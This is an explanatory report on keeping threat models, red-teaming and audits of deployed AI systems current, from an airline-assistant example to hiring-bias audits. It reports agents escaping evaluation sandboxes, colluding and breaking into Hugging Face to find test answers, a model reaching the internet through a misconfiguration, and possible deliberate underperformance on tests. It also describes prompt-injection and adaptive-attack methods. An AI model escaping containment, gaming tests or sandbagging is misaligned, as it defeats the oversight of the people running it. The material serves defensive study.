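- Denial of service: a flood of messages makes the assistant unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege: a passenger gains access to staff functions.

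Analysts usually start from a data flow diagram and apply STRIDE or a similar framework to it, according to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026). The method is systematic, but its categories are broad. "Tampering", for example, does not specify how someone would tamper with a language model.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, describes the steps an attacker takes against an AI system and common techniques for each step. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that defenders check, for each step, whether a weakness in their own product would allow it. If every step is possible, the attack belongs in the threat model.

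The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes short lists of common risks. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* shows how an organisation can use them for a system already in operation. For prompt injection, in which text from outside changes what the model does, it recommends regular auditing of interactions and strict checks on inputs. For data poisoning, it recommends documenting and reviewing every change to training data, code and settings. It also recommends regular security assessments after deployment to defend against model theft and other risks. Its labels for language model risks come from OWASP's 2023 list, which OWASP has since revised, so the references in a threat model need updating as well.

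These catalogues come from security, where attackers usually cause the harm. None of STRIDE's six categories fits a case where a system answers an honest passenger's question with a false promise of a refund. Nobody has posed as someone else or altered data, for example. OWASP's list comes closer, with entries for excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job requires) and overreliance. Microsoft asks teams to treat accidents as seriously as attacks, and names three common patterns: users overestimate what the system can do, use its answers outside their intended context, or accept errors that the design makes hard to spot.

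Harm from the AI model's own conduct is also easy to leave out, because a conventional diagram treats the model as a component to protect and people outside the system as the possible causes of harm. The airline can add the model to its list of actors, alongside the fraudster and the confused passenger. Microsoft's advice to set "never do" boundaries also helps, because a rule such as "never send one passenger's data to another" applies regardless of who or what causes the breach.

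Catalogues of attacks can also make updating slow. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that a team working from ATLAS has to analyse its product again for every new attack. They propose recording once how each weakness could affect each AI asset, such as the model, its training data or the documents it looks up. Suppose the airline has recorded that a contractor's account can edit the fare rules. When researchers publish a new attack that requires planting text in documents the model looks up, staff can search the record for weaknesses that would allow it and find the contractor's account without analysing the product again. The record still needs revision when the product changes.

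### Updating what a change affects

*Continuous TRAIL* (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), published in 2025 by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes how a team can revise its threat model itself. The consultancy wrote it for clients who had just received a threat model and would keep changing their systems.

It recommends that the team keep at least four things current while a system is still being developed: the trust zones (groups of components that share a level of access), the connections between zones, the actors who might cause harm, and the assumptions. It does not expect the team to maintain every table and diagram. Once the design is stable, the team can return to the individual components, the sensitive data, and the routes each actor could take to reach them.

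Trail of Bits ties the update to the change itself. Before developers can merge a significant change into the product, somebody has to work out and document what it does to security. Four questions show which entries need attention:

- Does the change add a component?
- Does it add a trust zone?
- Does it introduce a new actor, such as a new type of user?
- Does it create a connection between trust zones?

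The team adds a new component to an existing zone only if someone who gained access to another component in that zone would automatically reach the new one too. Otherwise, the new component gets its own zone. The team then checks whether each new connection breaks an earlier assumption, which controls protect it, and whether any actor could use it to gain access they did not have before.

Trail of Bits doesn't prescribe a format, but one option it suggests is keeping the threat model as text files alongside the code. Each edit then has a date, an author and a link to the change that prompted it, so an auditor can see what the team believed at any point and why it later changed its mind. The record should also explain how the team dealt with each risk and why it chose that remedy, or why it accepted the risk.

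One option Trail of Bits gives is to make a single person responsible for the whole threat model. For an AI system, it makes sense to go further and give every assumption an owner, because different people can notice when each one fails. At the airline, the manager who handles the provider's contract will hear about a new model and the pricing team will know about new fare rules, but neither reads the code.

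Every threat should also have a test and a live signal. If the threat is that the assistant reveals another passenger's booking, the test is a set of attempts to make it do so, and the signal is the number of lookups in which the booking does not belong to the logged-in passenger. If that number rises, staff can check the threat's entry to see which assumption has failed. Microsoft's guidance lists the logs this requires: the prompts and their context, a record of what caused each action, and a warning when untrusted data influences an output.

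The Trail of Bits procedure begins when the team changes something, but the provider can alter the model, or passengers can adapt to it, without anyone at the airline submitting a code change. In those cases, a live signal or the owner of an assumption has to trigger the review, with a periodic reading of the whole document as a backup.

### An assistant gains email and memory

Suppose the airline lets its assistant send emails and remember past sessions. The system now has two new components, an email service and a memory store, and a new connection from the assistant to people outside the conversation. The login system, refund cap and payment route haven't changed, so staff can leave those entries alone at first and focus on the changes.

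| New power | Assumption that fails | Threat that appears | Test to add | Live signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Only the passenger in the conversation sees the reply | The assistant sends booking details to a stranger | Ask it in many ways to write to an address that is not on the booking | Emails to addresses not on the booking |
| Email | A passenger can question a wrong answer on the spot | A false refund promise arrives as a written commitment | Repeat the refund questions with answers sent by email | Errors in a weekly sample of emails |
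| Memory | Each conversation starts afresh | Text planted in one session changes what the assistant does in a later one | Plant an instruction, then open a new session | Stored memories that contain instructions |
| Memory | The assistant sees only one passenger's details | People who share an account see each other's plans | Hold sessions as two members of one family | Memories used for a different traveller |
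| Memory | Fare information comes from the daily copy | The assistant repeats an old rule that it remembers | Change a rule between two sessions | Age of the fare information in memory |

Three of the five threats need no attacker: the false promise, the shared account and the old fare rule. The old fare rule is easy to miss because the airline had already solved that problem with a daily fare-rule update. Memory gives the assistant a second source of fare information, which the update does not reach. A team that reviewed only the email and memory components would find the daily update still working.

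Remedies for most of these threats come from standard practice. Microsoft recommends giving a system only the access it needs, so the email tool might send emails only to the address on the booking. It also recommends requiring human approval for risky or irreversible actions, which could include any email that promises money, and clearly marking untrusted text, which could include memories.

The airline also needs to test the two new powers, email and memory, together. Text planted in memory in January could trigger an email in March, long after the person who planted it has left the conversation. The table covers the two powers separately, so the airline would need to add a row for the combination, with a test that runs across several sessions.

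### A failed assumption at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 forced OpenAI to revise its assumptions about a test environment. The company was measuring how well several models could attack software, to decide which safeguards they would need. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, escaped the sandboxes. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

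OpenAI's accounts describe several beliefs that proved wrong. Staff had tested the sandbox and expected it to hold. The agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that they could still get out through shared services. Trail of Bits' questions about connections would cover such a path only if the team counted the model as an actor that might use it.

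OpenAI had also meant each agent to work independently on its own task. The agents found ways to communicate and shared what they discovered, which let them do more together than any could alone. A threat model that rated each agent individually would have underestimated the danger of the group.

The third mistake was misjudging where the risk lay. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. These evaluations ran without its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and without the safeguards that protect its customers. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore weak evidence about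 ChatGPT in ordinary use, but it shows that a company can secure its product without securing its internal research.

There were warning signs before the assumptions failed. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected service and let the evaluations resume. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems within a week. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed signals, and OpenAI has said that some of them should have prompted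 an earlier response.

Those who made the July repair fixed a fault in the service but did not revisit the belief that agents would stay isolated and work alone. If that belief had been a written assumption with an owner, there would have been someone to report the May observation to. It is impossible to know whether the owner would have stopped the evaluations.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on a static assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. In his view, each new capability that an agent acquires during a long task should prompt a fresh decision about its tools and whether it should continue. This would require more than a review whenever developers change the code, since an agent can acquire a new capability in the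 middle of a run. Alabi spoke a month before OpenAI published its reports, which put more weight on gaps in monitoring and escalation.

OpenAI now holds that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and designs its research systems assuming that an attacker or a model may take over any one part of them. High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network restrictions. OpenAI also requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. It expects responders to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm.

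OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with this incident in mind. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had yet seen.

OpenAI also warns in its report that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Reviewing only the parts that a change affects can miss these gaps, because each review can be correct even if the combined changes are unsafe. To address this, OpenAI has its own AI agents repeatedly attack its systems to check that the essential protections still hold. It was still developing the automated version of this testing when it published the report.

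Later documents continue the revision. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the guidelines would change with experience. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged safeguards in layers, including sandboxing, across research, internal use and public release.

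### How accurate are threat models?

Even careful updating helps little if the original analysis missed most of the threats. Researchers usually measure threat modelling by productivity (the number of valid threats a team finds per hour), precision (the share of its listed threats that are valid) and recall (the share of all valid threats that it finds). If experts know of 20 threats and a team lists 15, of which 12 are on the experts' list, its precision is 80% and its recall is 60%. Recall matters most for safety, because teams don't build safeguards against threats they haven't listed.

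Scandariato and colleagues measured precision, recall and productivity in a 2015 study of students using STRIDE. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) summarises the result as higher precision and recall with lower productivity. The summary gives no figures or comparison group, so it does not show how many threats a typical team overlooks.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that applied STRIDE to each element of the diagram with teams that applied it to each interaction between elements. According to a summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the teams that examined interactions did somewhat better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant. The experiment did not count missed threats, so it could not measure recall.

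*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) studied practitioners in the car industry rather than students. One team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, a variant that focuses on the most important risks.

| Result | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats listed | 27 | 13 |
| Correct | 12 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and high priority | 4 | 8 |

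The study gives both teams perfect precision because it excludes the vague entries. If it had counted them as failures, the STRIDE team's precision would have been 44%. Only one team used each method, so the difference could come from the people rather than the technique. Still, vague entries make a threat model harder to update, because a later reader cannot tell whether a change affects a vaguely described threat.

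Automation might make frequent updates practical, but tests so far are discouraging. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. Some of the models had extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". The models were also sorting threats that had already been described, which is easier than noticing new ones.

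Such tools are hard to evaluate. *AegisShield* (2025), for example, compares an AI tool's threats with experts' threats, partly by measuring how similar the texts are. A tool that misses the same threats as the experts can still score well. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* instead checks the results against applications with known flaws. This is a firmer standard for security weaknesses, but it would not show whether a tool had anticipated passengers trusting a wrong answer.

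These studies examine how well people or programs analyse a system once, so they don't show whether teams that revise their threat model after each change have fewer incidents than teams that don't. Researchers could test the benefit of revising by giving two groups of teams the same system and the same series of changes, letting only one group revise its threat model, and counting the flaws that each group missed. According to surveys cited in *ThreatForest* (2026), many organisations never make a threat model at all, or make one only for their most critical systems.

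## How is a deployed system stress-tested repeatedly?

An up-to-date threat model gives testers a list of failures to provoke. After every change, they need to check that old faults have not come back, which they can do with little effort by rerunning stored tests. They also need to find faults nobody has seen yet, which takes people or programs that try something else when an attempt fails.

### Rerunning known cases

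A regression suite is a stored set of test cases that staff rerun whenever the system changes. The airline's suite might hold the nine wrong refund answers from its audit, every attack that once worked, and a few hundred ordinary questions to check that a stricter assistant has not started refusing honest passengers. A program can run the suite overnight after any change to the model, the instructions, the fare rules or a tool. The suite is good at catching repaired faults that return, but it cannot catch a fault that none of its cases test for.

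Testers run serious cases many times because a language model's output varies. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, a single run misses it 90% of the time, while thirty runs all miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Testers then compare failure rates, although repeating these comparisons every night will produce some false alarms by chance.

Replay tests a new version of a system on records of real conversations. The airline's staff take last month's conversations, remove the personal data, send the passengers' messages to the new version and compare its replies with the old ones. The messages include half-sentences and odd requests that testers are unlikely to invent. Replay works best for the first reply in a conversation, because if the new version asks a question where the old one gave an answer, the passenger's next recorded message no longer fits. Staff also have to disconnect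 the real refund tool so that the test doesn't issue last month's refunds again.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The figure is OpenAI's own. Replay also cannot show how live agents might react to a new safeguard.

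### Looking for new failures

A human red team can use knowledge that no stored test contains. Someone who has worked in airline fraud knows which stories persuade staff to bend the rules, and changes the story when the first one fails. The work is slow and expensive, and two teams may find different faults. Some companies also invite outside testers. OpenAI reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, have worked with it to test its safeguards against biological misuse and to look for security faults in whole products.

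An automated attacker is a program, often a language model, that tries an attack, observes the result and revises its next attempt. It can make thousands of attempts against every new version of a system. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's security researchers found the first successful prompt injections against its Gemini models by hand, but that manual testing could not keep up with the pace of development. Automated attackers need some signal that an attempt came close, because they can't learn from attempts that all fail in the same way.

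Companies can also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of faults. These attract people with skills the company lacks, and they usually test the live product. But the reports arrive irregularly, and a month with few reports could mean either that the system is sound or that the reward is too small.

A public competition concentrates the same kind of effort into a short period. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports one in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper acknowledges that the rules favoured attackers, who could see the full conversation. Even so, at a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker who tries 200 times will succeed once on average.

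The last method is a trial release, in which the company gives the new version to a small share of users and withdraws it if errors or complaints rise. This shows how real people respond to the new version, which other tests can only imitate. It also exposes those people to any faults, so it should come after the other tests. The company will miss any problem it doesn't measure, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

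Small trials are also slow to reveal rare faults. If the airline gives the new assistant 1% of its 20,000 daily conversations, the assistant handles 200 a day. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would not appear on about four days out of five.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates safety

Developers often test a defence against a published list of attacks. They may have designed or trained the defence with those attacks in mind, so a good score may show only that it stops attacks they already knew about. Real attackers try something else when an attempt fails. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it changes in response to the defence.

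Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that change the text given to the model let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

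Other researchers have since found similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that scored best on a fixed benchmark, including MetaSecAlign and a filter called PIGuard. Part of that gap arises because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 cases already known to be vulnerable. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one fixed benchmark often failed on others.

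The two studies that tested MetaSecAlign and PIGuard also show that adaptive attacks vary in strength. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign and 71% against PIGuard, well above the 50% maximum in the later study. The studies used different models, tasks and attackers, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a success rate under adaptive attack applies only to the attacker tested, and a better attacker may succeed more often.

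A defender could object that such tests are unrealistically harsh. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and chose, for each defence, the attack they thought most likely to work. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The 96% therefore does not estimate how many real attacks would succeed. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. For the airline, a fixed set gives a rough idea of how the assistant would cope with someone copying an old trick from the internet. An adaptive test is more relevant to the refund tool, because money attracts people who will keep trying.

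It makes sense to run fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones, because adaptive attacks do not always do better. Shi and colleagues tried three automated attackers against eight defences, comparing an adaptive version of each attack with a non-adaptive version developed against an undefended model. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations, and the non-adaptive version did better in the other eight. A weak result from an adaptive attacker can mean that the defence disrupted the attacker's search but left the system open to an attack developed elsewhere.

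Human testers remain valuable too. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a competition of more than 500 people succeeded in every scenario. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools their efforts.

### Programmes at Google and OpenAI

Google runs automated attackers against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Its testers create artificial conversations containing private information, such as a passport number, and the attacker tries to make the model send that information to an outsider. The testers hold back some conversations to check that an attack works on cases it was not tuned on. Google then trains the next version on successful attacks paired with safe responses.

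It used this procedure for Gemini 2.5. The team first reran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which looked like a large improvement. The team then let three automated attackers adapt to the new model, with these success rates:

| Automated attacker | Email task, Gemini 2.0 | Email task, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar task, Gemini 2.5 |
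|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six combinations fell from 89% to 42%, so the training helped, but much less than the old attacks had suggested. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

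Google produced these figures itself, testing the Flash version of the model without the other safeguards in its products. Adding one safeguard, a written warning not to reveal private information, cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning is a drawback when users want the assistant to pass private details to someone they trust.

OpenAI has a similar programme for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages and act on them for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained as an attacker through reinforcement learning. The attacker tests each idea on a simulated copy of the agent. It has an advantage over real attackers because it can see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office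 reply, but the attack made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for ways to improve the monitoring and other safeguards. It can also feed attacks observed in real use into the same process. By December 2025 it had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It gives no success rates before or after the retraining, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the agent became. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

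A third programme tests the barriers around models still in training. In November 2026 OpenAI said it continuously sets teams of its strongest models to attack its research environment. The models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. The test gets harder as the attacking models improve, unless a model detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

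In September, a model in training used such a gap, a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet. According to OpenAI's account, reported by Business Today, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring limits how long a gap stays open when red teaming fails to find it in advance.

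### How test sets wear out

A test set loses value with use. One cause is leakage, when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model may pass by remembering them. Companies can cause this by training on the attacks that worked. Once the airline's provider has trained a model on a particular attack, testers can use that attack to check whether the repair has lasted, but they learn little from it about new attacks. To measure those as well, they need a private set that never enters training.

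A test is saturated when nearly every system passes it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Even a defence that did nothing would have appeared almost perfect on that model.

Test items can also be faulty from the start, and the faults matter more as systems improve. Developers have used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare models' coding ability. It doesn't test safety, but safety tests can go wrong in the same ways. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each problem.

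Auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems they examined (59.4%). Even the most capable model or person would have found these 82 extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the automatic check required specific implementation details and so rejected many correct answers.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because they gave its model trouble. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set of 500. If all the others were sound, a model that solved every fair problem would score about 84%. A score well above that might come from leaked answers instead of better programming. OpenAI reported that leakage had affected the benchmark and advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks,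 so an independent audit would carry more weight, but these findings are a good reason to check a replacement benchmark before relying on it.

A faulty check in a safety test may count a harmless answer as a failure or miss a harmful one. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic graders are themselves models that an attacker can fool, and they confirmed their successful attacks by hand. When the airline replaces worn-out items, it should run the old and new sets on the same version of the assistant at least once. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a change in the score came from the assistant or from the test.

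### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the airline draws 1,000 conversations at random from the logs and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If each conversation fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. The chance that 1,000 independent conversations all succeed is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The airline looks for the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

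(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a system's failure rate were above about 0.3%, 1,000 trials with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This 0.3% is called the upper 95% confidence limit. The rule of three approximates the limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, provided none of them failed.

The 0.3% limit is the highest failure rate the test cannot exclude, and the true rate may be far lower. At 0.3%, a service with a million uses a day would have 3,000 failures a day, and the airline, with 20,000 conversations a day, would have 60. Testers would need about three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million.

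The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every failure. If the checker misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%. The result applies only to the version and kind of use that the airline sampled.

Attacks usually break a more basic assumption, that the trials are a random sample. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive arrangements with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three cannot be used to put an upper limit of 0.02% on the filter's failure rate, because one automated attacker chose all those attempts, partly on the basis of earlier ones, and the next attacker may choose differently.

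Google's results show how badly the rule could mislead. On the calendar task, Beam Search never succeeded against Gemini 2.5. A tester who used only Beam Search could have repeated it many times and calculated a very low limit, even though TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the same model on the same task.

*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, handles this problem well. It tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, but in most configurations the attacker never received a success signal to learn from. The paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

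A red team that finds nothing can still report who attacked the system, what they knew about its defences, how many attempts they made and which methods they used. The airline can then ask for different people or methods in the next round. The engineers of the filter that stopped all 15,000 attacks could also read its code and work out which replies it would block, which they cannot do by reading a model's trained parameters.

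## How is an audit repeated on a system in use?

The evidence for an audit of a system in use usually comes from one of three sources. Decision records show whom or what the system helped to select, and sometimes what happened afterwards. Probes are inputs the auditor makes up, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or an account run by a simulated user. Usage logs contain real conversations and the actions of AI agents.

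Records, probes and logs each give an auditor incomplete evidence. Records contain only what somebody chose to write down, and probes cover only the cases the auditor thought of. Logs show the system's response to a person but seldom what the person did next.

### The steps of one round

The steps are much the same for all three kinds of evidence. The examples below use a tool that shortlists job applicants for the first two and the airline's assistant for the third.

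| Step | Decision records | Probes | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the standard | Women's and men's shortlisting rates differ by less than a fifth | Changing the name moves the shortlisting rate by less than 1 percentage point | At most 1 in 100 refund answers contradicts the fare rules |
| Fix the population | All applications this quarter | 2,000 pairs of applications for a set list of jobs | All refund answers this quarter |
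| Fix the measure | Applicants shortlisted, divided by applicants, for each group | Difference in shortlisting rate between the two names | Share of wrong answers, graded by written instructions |
| Record the version | Dates of changes to the software and to staff guidance | Model name, settings and date | Model name, instructions, fare rules and tools |
| Collect | Export every entry, even incomplete ones | Send all the pairs within a few days | Draw 400 answers at random |
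| Compare | Same groups and stages as last quarter | Same pairs as last quarter | Same grading instructions as last quarter |
| Report | Rates, missing data and changes, to the head of recruitment | Rates and failed requests, to the head of recruitment | Error rate and examples, to the head of customer service |

Two rounds of an audit are comparable if only the system has changed between them. The auditor can easily keep the probes the same by sending them again. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a study of human employers, research assistants also kept the time of year the same. They ran identical résumé audits from April to July in both 2016 and 2017, sending four randomly generated résumés to each of 9,220 job adverts. Using the same months prevents seasonal changes in hiring from being mistaken for a change in discrimination.

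An auditor working from records and logs cannot hold the cases constant, but can adjust for a change in the mix of cases. For example, when the strike raised the airline's error rate from 0.875% to 3.5%, applying the new error rate for each kind of question to the old mix would still have given 0.875%. Both figures belong in the report, since 3.5% is what passengers experienced and 0.875% shows that the assistant itself did not get worse.

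The grader has to stay constant too. If the airline replaces the model that grades its answers, it should regrade last quarter's answers with the new one, which it can do only if it kept them. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to save whole audits so that they could repeat an attack after a repair and compare versions of the system. The tool tested in that study already stores the full exchange, the automated assessments and the auditor's final judgement.

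### Decision records: a hiring audit in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers among registered job seekers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The study is retrospective and not part of a live auditing programme. It recommends more continuous evaluation, a service that audit firms could provide. Galdón-Clavell works for one such firm, Eticas, which carried out the study.

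The audit divides the process into seven stages, most of which leave little for an auditor to examine.

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | A set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | Any record of the terms |
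| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | How the platform ranks people, and which filters the analyst used (sex and age are available) |
| 5 | TalentClue returns profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

Galdón-Clavell's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, which gives a ratio of 0.786. US guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. This threshold is a convention and does not settle whether anyone broke the law. Neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent number.

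A ratio can make a small difference look large when few people are selected. Here, 0.786 means that about two fewer women are shortlisted per 100 considered. An auditor should therefore also report the two rates.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
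| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The overall hiring figures show none of this. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, and an auditor who checked only these figures would have reported no problem.

The contrast is slightly less clear than it looks, because the overall figure is for hiring while the ratios in the table are for shortlisting. The agency's data on hiring is also its poorest. The salary bands cannot cover every entry, since analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, a higher rate than in any of the three bands.

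The records show where women fared worse but not why. They don't include people's qualifications, skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not check whether equally qualified people had equal chances. The cause could be who registered, how TalentClue filtered them or whom the analysts picked. Gender is also missing from 24% of the records.

A gap in the data can itself be a finding. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, yet none appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or searches may have excluded them, but someone may also have removed them when preparing the data.

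Results for very small groups need particular caution. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in only 10 of 285 entries (an impact ratio of 0.295) and sent none of them on to an employer. The shortlisting gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The lack of any forwarded candidates is much weaker evidence of a disparity, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even for Spanish candidates. At that rate, 285 entries would produce only one or two.

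Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, and a gap measured in percentage points tends to shrink when both rates do. If the numbers of men and women were roughly equal, the impact ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the lower rates alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points. So women's relative chances improved, but more than half of the fall in the gap came from the drop in the overall shortlisting rate.

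Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the process became fairer or the pool of candidates changed. There is no record of a retrained model or a deliberate attempt to close the gap. The gap was large in 2017 and small in 2022, so an auditor who had looked at only one of those years would have missed the change.

### Probes: matched applications

Matched applications avoid the problem of missing qualifications because the auditor writes the applications. In a 2004 study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under names that suggested a Black or a white applicant. Since the auditor assigns the names, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the names.

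Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this design to 14 language models released between 2023 and 2026. They took 6,006 real job adverts and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. They gave each model the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer an applicant a telephone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

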